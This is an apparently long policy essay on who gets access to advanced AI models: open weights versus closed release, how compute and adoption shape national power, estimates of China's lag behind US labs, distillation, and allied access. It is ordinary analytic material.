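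Parity between states isn't enough to prevent this. If the American and Chinese governments had equally good AGI and nobody else had any, each might restrain the other abroad, but citizens of neither country would have much protection at home. That protection depends on legislators, auditors, competing companies and the public within each country having access too. Wide access also doesn't solve the other two problems. An army of robots that obeys only the president is dangerous even if every citizen has an equally clever assistant on their phone. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think a serious risk would remain even if several companies had equally capable AI, which is why they also want legal limits on military AI and audits for secret loyalties.

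They would ideally give the public access to general intellectual and strategic capabilities. If that proved too dangerous, they would still want many people inside the companies, their auditors, and the executive and legislative branches of government to have them. But they want any version of a model that lacks safeguards to be secured tightly enough to stop even the company's chief executive.

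### Open weights and the problem of recall

Advocates of open weights want to go further and publish the model itself. Bernardi and colleagues list the usual reasons: open models stimulate innovation, spread decision-making power, weaken a few companies' hold on the market, and let outsiders examine how the models work. In 2026 much of the public argument for open weights was about cost. That July the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which it planned to make fully downloadable. Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist quoted in DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), said that Kimi K3 "commoditizes frontier models", because nearly all customers would rather accept a slightly weaker model than pay 10 to 20 times more. He also said that open release lets Chinese laboratories enlist developers around the world to test and improve their models.

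The Trump administration responded by threatening to block American access to Chinese models and to sanction them over alleged theft of intellectual property. According to DW, the Chinese government called the accusations baseless and the threats "technological bullying" meant to contain China's rise. A country outside the dispute may prefer a downloadable model because neither Washington nor Beijing can switch off a copy that runs on the country's own machines. But it can't count on getting the next model, because the laboratory may keep that one private.

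A developer can't recall an open model once people have downloaded the weights. If a company finds that its closed model helps people make weapons, it can change the model or cut off the users, but it can't do either with downloaded copies of an open model. Open models have already made it easier to produce fake sexual images of real people and of children. Testing before release helps, but it can only cover the methods known at the time, and a later technique may draw out abilities that the testers never saw.

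Defenders of open release can reply that closed models also leak, as Meta's Llama did a week after the company began giving it to researchers on request. Secrecy is unreliable, but a model that might leak is still safer than one that is certain to be public. A better reply is that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to what people can already do with other models and tools. Perry World House suggests setting standards for how rigorously developers assess this risk. Such standards could still allow danger to build up gradually, with each of ten releases adding only a little to the one before and the tenth being far more dangerous than the first.

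Another reply, drawn from the concentration argument, is that a monopoly may be just as hard to undo. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear that a coup leader with advanced AI could stay in power indefinitely. Nobody can recall an open model, which makes it dangerous in a terrorist's hands. On this view, it also makes the model a dependable check on power, because no company or government can withdraw access when people most need it to resist.

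Staged release is the obvious compromise. Developers offer a new model through a monitored service first, and publish the weights only when defences are ready. But here the two arguments for wide access conflict. An adaptation buffer exists only while some people have a capability that others lack, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear that kind of exclusive access. A longer buffer gives hospitals more time to prepare, but also gives someone planning to seize power more time to act. Their fallback of sharing the strongest models early with auditors, legislators and several branches of government would reduce the risk of a power grab without publishing the weights, provided that those people had enough access and computing power to notice a plot and act against it.

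## The case that equal access would not bring equal power

Two owners of the same model can get very different results from it, because one has more chips to run it on or is better at using it. If those differences are large, a country could lose its lead in models and still keep most of its advantage in wealth and military strength. Arguments over restricting AGI often focus instead on who has the model.

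### What a model leaves unequal

CNAS lists five ways in which AGI could change the balance of power between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over the information people see, new military capabilities, loss of control over AI, and the political effects that follow. Having a model is not enough for the first three. For example, firms have to use it before the economy grows, and somebody has to build and deploy any weapon it designs. Loss of control could leave the model's owner weaker than before. CNAS still treats access as important, recommending that the United States prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first.

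Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, separates these differences with a mathematical model of two competing economies. AGI in this model can do any job that a person can. The ratio between the two countries' incomes per person is

(capital ratio)^0.3 × (quality ratio × deployment ratio)^0.7

Capital means factories, machinery and the like, and 0.3 is roughly the share of national income that goes to its owners. Quality is how productive the technology makes each worker. Deployment is the total amount of labour, human and artificial, per person.

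Suppose both countries have the same AGI and each AI worker does as much as one human. The first country runs 19 AI workers per person and the second runs one. Counting the humans, the first has 20 units of labour per person and the second has two, so the deployment ratio is 10. If quality and capital per person are equal, the first country's income per person is 10^0.7, or about five times the second's. If the first also has ten times the capital per person, its income per person is ten times as high. Equal access makes the quality ratio equal to one but does not directly change the deployment or capital ratios.

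Even if countries had equally good AI, that equality might not last. In Sytsma's simulations, a country that deploys AI widely can improve its technology through experience and spend its extra income on more chips. In one simulated case, the gap widened over 20 years even though AI workers were only about as productive as humans and the leader's technology spread quickly to the follower. In other cases, the follower caught up. Some inputs, including how much a country learns from deployment, have no historical precedent, so Sytsma had to use very wide ranges for them. The simulations therefore show that a country could pull far ahead without a monopoly on AGI, but not how likely this is. They also leave out misuse and loss of control.

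### Why some users adopt faster

Military history has many examples of countries that had a technology and got little from it. The political scientist Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, set out in his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, explains this by arguing that whether a state or group adopts a new way of fighting depends on how much money it takes and how much the organization has to change. Aircraft carriers required a lot of money and major organizational change. The British navy pioneered them, but the American and Japanese navies did more to build their fleets around them. Suicide bombing costs very little, but a group has to change how it operates, and Horowitz found that older militant groups were less likely to take it up.

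A copy of AGI might be cheap enough for almost any organization, but using it well could require an air force to change how it trains officers, plans operations and decides who may give orders. The need for such changes doesn't necessarily favour the United States. An old and successful military has a lot to unlearn, and Horowitz's theory suggests that a newer organization might adapt faster.

In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Jeffrey Ding, who studies technology and international politics, argues that countries rise more by spreading general-purpose technologies throughout their economies than by dominating the new industries that produce them. These technologies, such as electricity, are useful in nearly every industry. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States was better at spreading new machinery across its industries, partly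 because it trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. OpenAI similarly notes in a paper on international security that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic strength have often affected the balance of power more than particular weapons have.

If Ding is right, how well countries use AI matters more than how good their models are, so a tie in models would leave the more important contest undecided. Ding thinks the United States is better placed to win it. But according to CNAS, American laboratories care more about reaching AGI than Chinese ones do. A country that puts more of its effort into using the AI it already has might gain more from a tie.

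Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, expect adoption to be slow everywhere. In *AI as Normal Technology* they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades. In a talk based on the essay, Narayanan described four stages: the invention of a method, the products built on it, the first use of those products, and the wider adaptation that follows. A language model is an invention, and a code editor that uses it is a product. Factories adopted electricity in the same stages. Owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners rearranged their factories around small motors on individual machines.

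Narayanan and Kapoor think this would hold even if AI learned to improve itself. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their companion to the essay, explains that many limits on AI's power are outside the AI system, so a better design can't remove them. For example, a drug company with a brilliant model would still have to test its drug on patients and wait for the results.

### What companies have gained so far

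Companies offer a rough test of these ideas, because many can buy access to the same models. In *The state of AI in 2025*, a survey published that November by the consulting firm McKinsey, 88% of respondents said their organizations regularly used AI in at least one part of the business, up from 78% a year earlier. Only 39% reported any effect on their organization's overall profits.

The respondents were judging their own companies, and "any effect" could mean a very small one. The 88% also includes companies that used AI in only one department, where it could hardly change the profits of the whole company. Still, far more companies used AI than reported any effect on their profits.

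A large gain in one task can produce only a small gain overall. Suppose that AI lets a software company's programmers write code five times as fast. Writing code had taken a quarter of the time needed for a release, and the rest of the work, such as deciding what to build and testing it, takes as long as before. Each release then takes 75% + 25% ÷ 5, or 80%, of the original time, so the company can produce 25% more releases. The extra releases might not earn it much, because people have limited use for new software.

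The survey fits the view that access alone doesn't bring success, but it covers AI that speeds up some tasks much more than others. AGI could do the testing and planning too, so a company held back mainly by that work might gain far more than companies have so far.

### How many copies each side can run

An organization can learn to use AGI better, but however well it does so, it can't run more copies than its chips allow. The number of copies it can run at once is

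total inference compute ÷ inference compute per copy

If two actors run the same model equally efficiently, each copy needs the same amount of compute, so the number of copies each actor can run is proportional to its compute.

Moonshot AI's official model description, *Kimi K3*, gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, the weights would fill about 1.4 terabytes. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a single installation would need at least ten chips to hold the weights, with almost no memory to spare.

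In practice ten chips aren't enough. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, Moonshot stores some parts of the model at higher precision, which takes more space. When Hyperstack, a chip rental company, downloaded the weights, they came to 1,561 gigabytes, which would take 12 chips to hold. That size is consistent with Moonshot's count of 2.8 trillion parameters, at about 4.5 bits each. The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026), a guide to running the model with free software, recommends two H200 servers, which normally hold eight chips each. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for larger services.

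Hyperstack ran the model on 32 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, which together rented for $64 an hour in July 2026. Running it for 30 days at that price would cost about $46,000, which many companies and some criminal groups could afford. A state that rented a million chips at the same price of $2 per chip per hour would pay about $17.5 billion a year, and could run 31,250 times as many copies of the model as a group with 32 chips.

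An installation is more than one worker, however, because it can process many requests at once. Moonshot charges $15 per million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces, to use Kimi K3 on its own servers, which gives some idea of what a single worker costs. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) gives the model's speed as about 33 tokens a second, or roughly 118,000 an hour. A copy writing nonstop would therefore cost about $1.80 an hour, and $64 an hour would pay for about 36 copies. The true number would be lower, because Moonshot also charges for the text the model reads.

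A small group might therefore have dozens of AI workers rather than one. This greatly increases what the group can do by itself, but it doesn't change the ratio between the group and the state, since the state's installations can also handle many requests. The group might still prefer to rent chips and run its own copy, because Moonshot could notice what it was doing and cut off its account.

Running the best open model also takes more hardware than it used to. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, had 671 billion parameters and used 37 billion of them at a time. Kimi K3 is about four times as large and uses 104 billion at a time. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets*, DeepSeek priced R1 as a discount alternative to the leading models, but Moonshot didn't do the same with K3. The cost of a given level of capability tends to fall, as it did with GPT-3, but an actor who wants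 to match the frontier has to keep buying more compute.

A country that suddenly got the weights of an American AGI couldn't quickly build the computing power to match. Sytsma cites construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip factories and 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres. Any American advantage in computing power would therefore probably outlast a leak by some years, unless the other country could buy or rent the computing power it lacked.

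### Could AGI supply what its users lack?

One objection to the argument from adoption is that AGI, unlike earlier technologies, could help people adopt it. An electric motor couldn't redesign a factory, but AGI could, and it could also train the staff, write the software and advise the managers. A country short of engineers in 1890 had to spend years educating more, whereas a country with AGI could run more copies of it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that gradual effects wouldn't make AI similar to past technologies.

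In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He also thinks economies could plausibly grow by tens of percent a year once robots had automated physical labour. These forecasts concern systems more capable than AGI, and nobody has observed anything like what they describe.

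Organizations lack more than skill, though. AGI might write an excellent plan for merging two government departments, but the minister who would lose a job has reason to block it. A general may not trust the system with a decision even if it would decide well. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) criticize writers who treat AGI as a universal solvent for human institutions. AGI would help much less with disagreements about who should be in charge than with shortages of expertise.

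Fast adoption also wouldn't make power equal if states still had unequal supplies of chips, and it might make power less equal. Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* considers the possibility that growth after AGI is superexponential, meaning that the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger. Suppose one economy is twice the size of another and each grows at a rate proportional to its size, starting at 20% and 10% a year. After five years the larger economy would be about four and a half times the size of the smaller. With equal and constant growth rates, it would still be twice the size. So if AGI removes the delays that Ding and Horowitz describe, differences in computing power and capital could matter more than before.

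None of this offers much protection against small groups that want to do harm. Economic output keeps rising as a country adds AI workers, so a country with a thousandth as many produces far less, but an attacker needs only enough copies of the AI to succeed once. If breaking into a company's network takes 20 copies working for a week, a shortage of chips won't stop a group that can afford to run 30, even if the government can afford 30 million. The government's larger number of copies still helps, because it can use them to find and fix weaknesses, but it has many targets to protect. Physical obstacles may stop some attacks, especially those that need rare materials or laboratory skill.

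Experiments could help settle both questions. To find out whether AI can replace missing skills, researchers could give well-run and badly run organizations the same model and computing budget, and repeat the experiment with each new generation of models. If the badly run ones caught up without hiring or retraining anyone, the history of slow adoption would be a poor guide to AGI. If the gap didn't narrow, Horowitz and Ding would have a much stronger case.

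Researchers could study attacks by running uplift trials in a simulated network and varying how many copies of the model each team may use. If success levelled off after a few dozen copies, a group that could spend $64 an hour would already have most of what it needed. If success kept rising into the thousands of copies, limits on computing power would be a defence against small groups, even if they had the same model as everyone else.

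## How far rival states are behind the United States

China is the only rival whose AI models come close to the best American ones, and its best models are about six or seven months behind. 80,000 Hours puts the lag at six and a half months across dozens of tests, and ChinaTalk gives nearly the same figure. Other estimates from 2026 range from six weeks to a year, and some analysts report a gap of only a few per cent. Much of this disagreement is about how to measure the gap.

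### Months and percentages

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, scores models on its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models, and adjusts for their difficulty so that models given different tests can be compared. By this measure, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

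Stanford University's 2026 AI Index puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). The figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. In March 2026 the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model had 1,464. Arena scores work like chess ratings, in which only the difference between two players matters. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink the percentage gap to 1.6% without changing how often each model wins.

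A difference of 39 points means that voters prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that voters prefer OpenAI's GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini, its smaller and cheaper version, at about the same rate. On the ECI, GPT-5 mini is level with a Google model that came out more than four months before GPT-5. A small lead on Arena can therefore correspond to months of progress.

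Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, also reports percentages. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* gives its figures as 6% in June 2026, 9% in May, and an average of 10–15% over the previous year. To turn such a gap into months, one has to know how fast scores are rising:

lag ≈ score gap ÷ rate at which the leader's score rises

A 6% gap in test scores is a one-month lag if American scores rise by 6% a month, but a one-year lag if they rise by 6% a year. Scores usually rise slowly on a test that models have almost mastered, because few unsolved questions remain, so a small gap on such a test can mean a long lag.

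The percentage gap also depends heavily on the test. Exame's *Modelos chineses reduzem distância para os EUA ao menor nível histórico* (2026) compares GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 scored about 5% lower than Claude on tasks in a computer terminal (81 to 85) and 50% lower on long programming projects (13 to 26).

### Why estimates in months differ

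When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated the lead as gone, though it added that American laboratories were building newer systems that could restore some of it. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, put K3 about a month and a half behind the US frontier on an index from the research firm Artificial Analysis, but about five months behind on a preliminary ECI score. The Artificial Analysis index gave 58% of its weight to short coding problems and tasks for AI agents, areas where Chinese models do well.

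Chinese models also tend to do better on tests whose questions are public. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* cites an analysis by Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, who found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. He suspects that Chinese laboratories "teach to the test", perhaps without meaning to. GLM-5.2, released after his analysis, was seven months behind on one private test and a year behind on another. But it beat a two-month-old OpenAI model on a new test of office work that it couldn't have trained for.

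The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement, because companies release models every few months and the lag grows between releases. Suppose that Chinese laboratories release a new best model every four months, and that each is four months behind on the day it appears. An analyst would then find a lag of four months just after a Chinese release and eight months just before the next, while the average would be six.

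The lag on any given day can be measured in two ways. The backward-looking lag is the time since American models first matched China's current best model. The forward-looking lag is the time China will need to match today's best American model. By scaling01's estimate, K3 was five months behind on the backward-looking measure, but Chinese models would take about 11 months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The forward-looking figure is less certain because it is a forecast, but it is more relevant to a government worried about one particular capability.

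Several of the lowest estimates of the gap compare open-weight models with closed ones. Analysts often treat this as a comparison between China and the United States because most of the best open models are Chinese. Epoch AI finds that open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a similar estimate of 4.4 months from Mozilla, which makes Firefox and campaigns for open models. Mozilla's estimate is for models running in data centres. The best open model that fits on a single server was 10 points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on a single chip was 23 points behind.

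Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, published in late November 2026, gives the highest recent estimate of China's lag, "up to nine months", but doesn't explain how it got this number. It also presents a lag of six to seven months for Zhipu's GLM-5.3 as general, although Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured only cybersecurity. Its better evidence is the Artificial Analysis index, where the leading American model had 65 points and the leading Chinese one 47. Mozilla's September report had found open models only about three points behind, but Artificial Analysis changed its tests in between, so part of the widening may come from the new tests.

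None of these figures is very precise. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 144.6 on the ECI, but its true score could plausibly be anywhere from 141 to 147. Since OpenAI's models improve by about 14 points a year, that range covers about five months of progress.

All the estimates also start from the day a company releases or announces a model. Anthropic's employees had a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the public heard of it. American companies seem to test their models longer before release, which could hide another month or so of their lead. Six to seven months is therefore a reasonable figure for released models, but the gap between the laboratories' best internal models is probably longer.

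### What six months is worth

One common measure of AI progress is the length of the tasks that models can do, counted in the time a skilled person would need. In software engineering this length has been doubling about every four months. If that continues, the leader can do tasks longer than the follower's by a factor of

2^(lag in months ÷ 4)

This comes to a factor of about 2.8 for a six-month lag and 4.8 for a nine-month lag. If the best American model can do tasks that take a person 12 hours, a model six months behind can do tasks that take a little over four hours, and one nine months behind can do tasks that take two and a half hours. The factors would be smaller if progress were slower. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks closed models can do doubles every 5.5 months, and at that rate the factor for a six-month lag would be 2.1.

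The difference in what models can do can grow even if the lag stays the same. If the length of tasks that models can do kept doubling every four months for another year, the American model could do tasks of 96 hours and the one six months behind could do tasks of 34 hours. The difference between them would have grown from about 8 hours to 62.

### Why cheaper training doesn't remove the lead

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explain why the leader can stay ahead even though training a model of a given quality gets cheaper every year. They distinguish an access effect, in which more actors can afford to reach a given level, from a performance effect, in which every actor, including the leader, can reach a higher level than before.

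Suppose an American laboratory has 1,600 chips, a Chinese one has 400, and a certain capability takes 1,600 chips to train. Over the next year, better methods cut the requirement to 400, and the Chinese laboratory trains a model with that capability (the access effect). But the American laboratory still has 1,600 chips, each of which now does the work of four, so it can train a model that would have needed 6,400 chips a year earlier (the performance effect). The Chinese laboratory therefore remains a year behind.

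The lag in this example depends on two things, the ratio of the two laboratories' computing power and the speed at which chips and methods improve:

lag in years = log(compute ratio) ÷ log(yearly improvement)

If the ratio is four and the yearly improvement is fourfold, the lag is one year. According to the 80,000 Hours podcast, the United States has about 16 times China's AI computing power, which by itself should put China about 13 months behind. The podcast attributes the 13-month figure only to "researchers". It cites the Institute for Progress for a separate claim that distillation halves the gap.

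These numbers are consistent. Sixteen times the compute is four doublings, so if those are worth 13 months, each is worth about three and a quarter. Quadrupling China's compute would remove two of the doublings and cut the lag to six and a half months, which is the lag that 80,000 Hours reports. This is presumably why it says that distillation is like having four times as many chips.

Analysts disagree about the compute ratio, though. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* uses a ratio of five. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* compares companies instead, and finds that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If each doubling of compute is worth three and a quarter months, a ratio of five implies a lag of about seven and a half months, and a ratio of ten implies about eleven.

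| Compute ratio | What it compares | Implied lag |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The two countries' compute (AI Futures Project) | 7.5 months |
| 10 | Anthropic's spending with that of MiniMax and Zhipu (Epoch AI) | 11 months |
| 16 | The two countries' AI compute (80,000 Hours) | 13 months |
| 50 | The AI compute each country manufactures (80,000 Hours) | 18 months |

This ratio affects how much of China's progress can be attributed to distillation. If the ratio is 16, China is six or seven months closer than expected from its chips, and distillation may explain the difference. With a ratio of five, compute alone accounts for nearly all of the observed lag, so distillation probably contributed little.

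National totals may also overstate China's position. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes dozens of Chinese companies building competitive models, while the American frontier is mainly a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Gul sees this as a strength, since China would survive the failure of any one company. But it also divides the country's chips among more companies, so China's largest training run may be smaller than the national ratio suggests.

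### Researchers, electricity and data

Chinese laboratories do a good deal of original research. DeepSeek, for example, invented a widely noticed method for making models more efficient. Chan argued in written testimony to a House committee that distillation doesn't fully explain Chinese progress, because American researchers recognize the innovations in Chinese papers as genuine.

*Keeping up with the GPTs* accepts this but doubts that a laboratory with a tenth of the compute can out-invent its rivals. Researchers need compute to test ideas, some inventions help more in larger training runs, and rich laboratories can hire the best people. Copying others' inventions helps a laboratory catch up and can be quick. For example, a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding system, within seven months. But the copier then has to do its own training run,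 which might take three months, while the leader keeps advancing.

China has plenty of talented researchers, and Anthropic agrees that compute is what holds them back. Many Chinese researchers work in the United States, however. Qian cites a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at one in 2025. But according to the Stanford report, the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. The people who came earlier may be staying while fewer new ones arrive. If so, the United States could lose some of its advantage in talent, but over many years.

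Almost two-thirds of China's electricity goes to industry, so its total output is a poor guide to how much it could use for AI. China's advantage in data is also doubtful. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of text on the web, and large Chinese platforms keep outsiders from collecting their content, so laboratories in both countries train their models on much the same web text. Raw text also matters less than it used to. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that OpenAI and Anthropic used 67% of their compute on the first stage of training, when models learn from raw text, in early 2024 and would use only 7% by late 2026. More than half now goes to post-training, which teaches the resulting model to reason and carry out tasks.

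### How much distillation helps

Distillation is most useful in post-training. American laboratories rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many ways of solving a problem and learns from the ones that work. This takes a lot of compute. A company that distils can train its model on the successful solutions and skip much of the trial and error. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes an experiment in which a small DeepSeek model learned from 800,000 examples written by a larger one. The small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

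Anthropic says that five Chinese companies collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months of 2026. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, estimates that China's lag could almost double without distillation, which roughly matches the Institute for Progress's figure. *Keeping up with the GPTs* contains a slightly more cautious guess, that distillation lets a laboratory match a stronger one with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. Small distilled models lose much of the knowledge in the models they are trained on, and some distilled models do well on popular benchmarks but badly elsewhere.

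Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, thinks that losing access to American models wouldn't greatly hamper Chinese laboratories. He thinks outputs from a frontier model give a new reasoning model a very good start but aren't the main cause of Chinese progress. He also points out that American companies spend billions of dollars on human experts who write out solutions for models to learn from, which he calls distilling from humans. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* finds that distillation can bring very large gains in areas where a laboratory has no training system of its own, and smaller gains elsewhere. This might explain why estimates differ so much, since studying one skill can give a very different answer from studying the average across skills.

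Chinese officials deny wrongdoing, and according to Tom's Hardware several leading Chinese laboratories dispute that their progress came from distillation. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) objects that American companies are describing a widely accepted technique as theft. The White House doesn't condemn the technique itself. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, as quoted by LawAI, calls legitimate distillation a "vital part" of making open models. The dispute is mostly about permission and scale, and resolving it wouldn't establish how much distillation narrows the gap, because a Chinese model would learn just as much from Claude's answers if Anthropic had agreed to supply them.

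Some of the doubts about distillation come from China. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. He reportedly wanted to avoid trouble with the White House, and also thought that a company that copied Claude could keep closing the gap but would struggle to get ahead. Amodei expects distillation to have much the same limit.

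### Chips from abroad and from home

80,000 Hours expects about two-thirds of China's AI computing power to come from American chips by the end of 2027. Some of these chips are bought legally. In January 2026 the United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, though the Chinese government told its AI companies to hold off on buying it to protect China's own chip industry. Other chips are smuggled. One network, which moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of chips, replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. Enforcement can reduce smuggling. After Malaysia began to require export permits for AI chips under American pressure, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

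Renting is the largest channel. The Chinese company Tencent has a deal to rent top chips from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway, but most of the rented computing power is in Malaysia and Singapore. In autumn 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting computing power to Chinese companies. According to Tom's Hardware, Bloomberg then found spare computing capacity in the region, and Reuters reported that Zhipu had delayed its releases for lack of chips. Both reports suggest that the new rules are working, at least for now. Most of the effect would appear in 2027, when Chinese companies release the models they are now training.

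China's own chips are improving but are still much weaker than Nvidia's. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimated that China might need 300,000 of Huawei's best chips to match 100,000 Nvidia B200s. In the next generation of chips, Huawei's Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, compared with 35–50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin, which also moves data to and from its memory about five times as fast. The supply of Chinese-made memory also limits Huawei, which could use it in only about 16% of its 2026 AI chips. The rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes.

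Many weak chips can sometimes replace fewer strong ones, but they then spend more time waiting for data from one another. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that Nvidia's connections between chips were over ten times as fast as the standard ones Huawei was using in 2025. Huawei has since developed its own connections. Chinese hardware is already good enough to train a widely used model. Meituan, a food-delivery company, trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips, and by the end of June 2026 it was among the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

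China could also steal an American model's weights. This would immediately remove its lag for that model, and benchmarks wouldn't reveal the change if the Chinese government used the model in secret. China would still have to learn how to train the next model or steal that one too.

### Russia, Iran and North Korea

The other main adversaries of the United States rely mostly on models developed abroad. Russia has its own AI developers, chiefly the bank Sber and the search company Yandex, but Yandex has said it started one of its 2025 models from the weights of Alibaba's open Qwen model. Iran and North Korea have released no models close to the frontier. In 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft reported that hackers linked to each of the three governments had used OpenAI's models.

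Russia, Iran and North Korea can all download Kimi K3 or its successors. If they can get enough chips to run these models, their access therefore lags the frontier by about as much as open-weight models do, roughly four months on Epoch AI's average. But they depend on Chinese companies continuing to publish their best models. Alibaba has already kept its larger Qwen 4 model closed. If others did the same, the three countries would have to ask for access to Chinese models or fall further behind.

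### How to tell whether the lag is closing

Trends drawn from 2026 data give conflicting forecasts. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up around August 2027. In July, scaling01's trend in Artificial Analysis scores showed China overtaking the United States in late 2027, while the trend in ECI scores showed no crossing. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, said early in 2026 that the gap might be widening. But *China to match Anthropic's top AI model in 2026* (Shen, 2026) reports that in June he predicted China would match Anthropic's Fable 5 before the end of the year.

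Predictions like Tang's suggest a better way to measure the lag, which is to record how each new American frontier model scores on private tests and count the months until any Chinese model scores as well. If China took 12, 10 and 8 months to match successive American models, the lag would be shrinking. scaling01's main forecast is that a Chinese model will match Mythos Preview in March 2027, with a likely range from late December 2026 to June 2027.

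The tests would have to be new as well as private. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so a fixed set can't compare models across several years. Researchers should also limit how much text each model may write while it works. In one study, a DeepSeek model used 23 times as many tokens as an OpenAI model to reach about the same result, and a country short of chips doesn't have the computing power to do that on millions of tasks.

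AI may soon do much of the work of building better AI. CNAS (2026) worries that distillation is passing American gains to China just as this begins, and notes that MiniMax already claims one of its models helped to train itself. Epoch AI expects automated research to favour whoever can run the most AI systems as researchers, which would widen the American lead even if the ratio of American to Chinese compute stayed the same.

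The autumn of 2026 also provides a rough test of how much distillation matters. Anthropic says that its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though it isn't sure this will last. If distillation closes half the gap, Chinese models should gradually fall to about 13 months behind American ones, whereas Beren would expect little change. The new limits on rented chips make the result harder to interpret, since they could slow Chinese laboratories at the same time. Researchers could partly separate the two effects by comparing companies. If ByteDance keeps to its founder's ban, the new defences should slow it less than they slow companies that relied on Claude, while the chip rules could still slow both.

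## Which allied states get access, and on what terms

American allies can buy chips that China can't, but none of them has a company whose models match the best American ones. They can rent American models, run open-weight models (often Chinese), or build their own. All three options leave them partly dependent on others.

### What each choice costs

Renting is the cheapest way to start, because the customer pays only for what it uses and needs no chips of its own. It's also the easiest access to lose, since the developer or the US government can end it overnight. *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (IO+, 2026), a Dutch commentary, warns that a foreign government can stop such a service "at the stroke of a pen".

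Once a country has downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can switch it off, but the developer may keep the next version private. Any government can afford to run Kimi K3 on 32 rented chips, which costs about $46,000 a month, but serving a whole health system would cost far more. The chips mostly come from Nvidia, a US company, so Washington keeps some influence even over countries that run Chinese models.

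Building a model costs much more. An H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. A run of 10^26 operations, a threshold American regulators have used to identify advanced models, would take about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that comes to about $140 million, and a run ten times larger would cost $1.4 billion. Failed experiments and salaries are extra, and the developer has to pay again for the next model.

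Mistral, a French company, is Europe's best-known AI developer. No foreign government can switch off a model that Mistral has trained and runs itself, but Mistral too relies on Nvidia's chips. One scenario in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* had a company in an EU country almost matching the American and Chinese leaders by the end of 2025, but no European company came that close.

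### The restricted models of 2026

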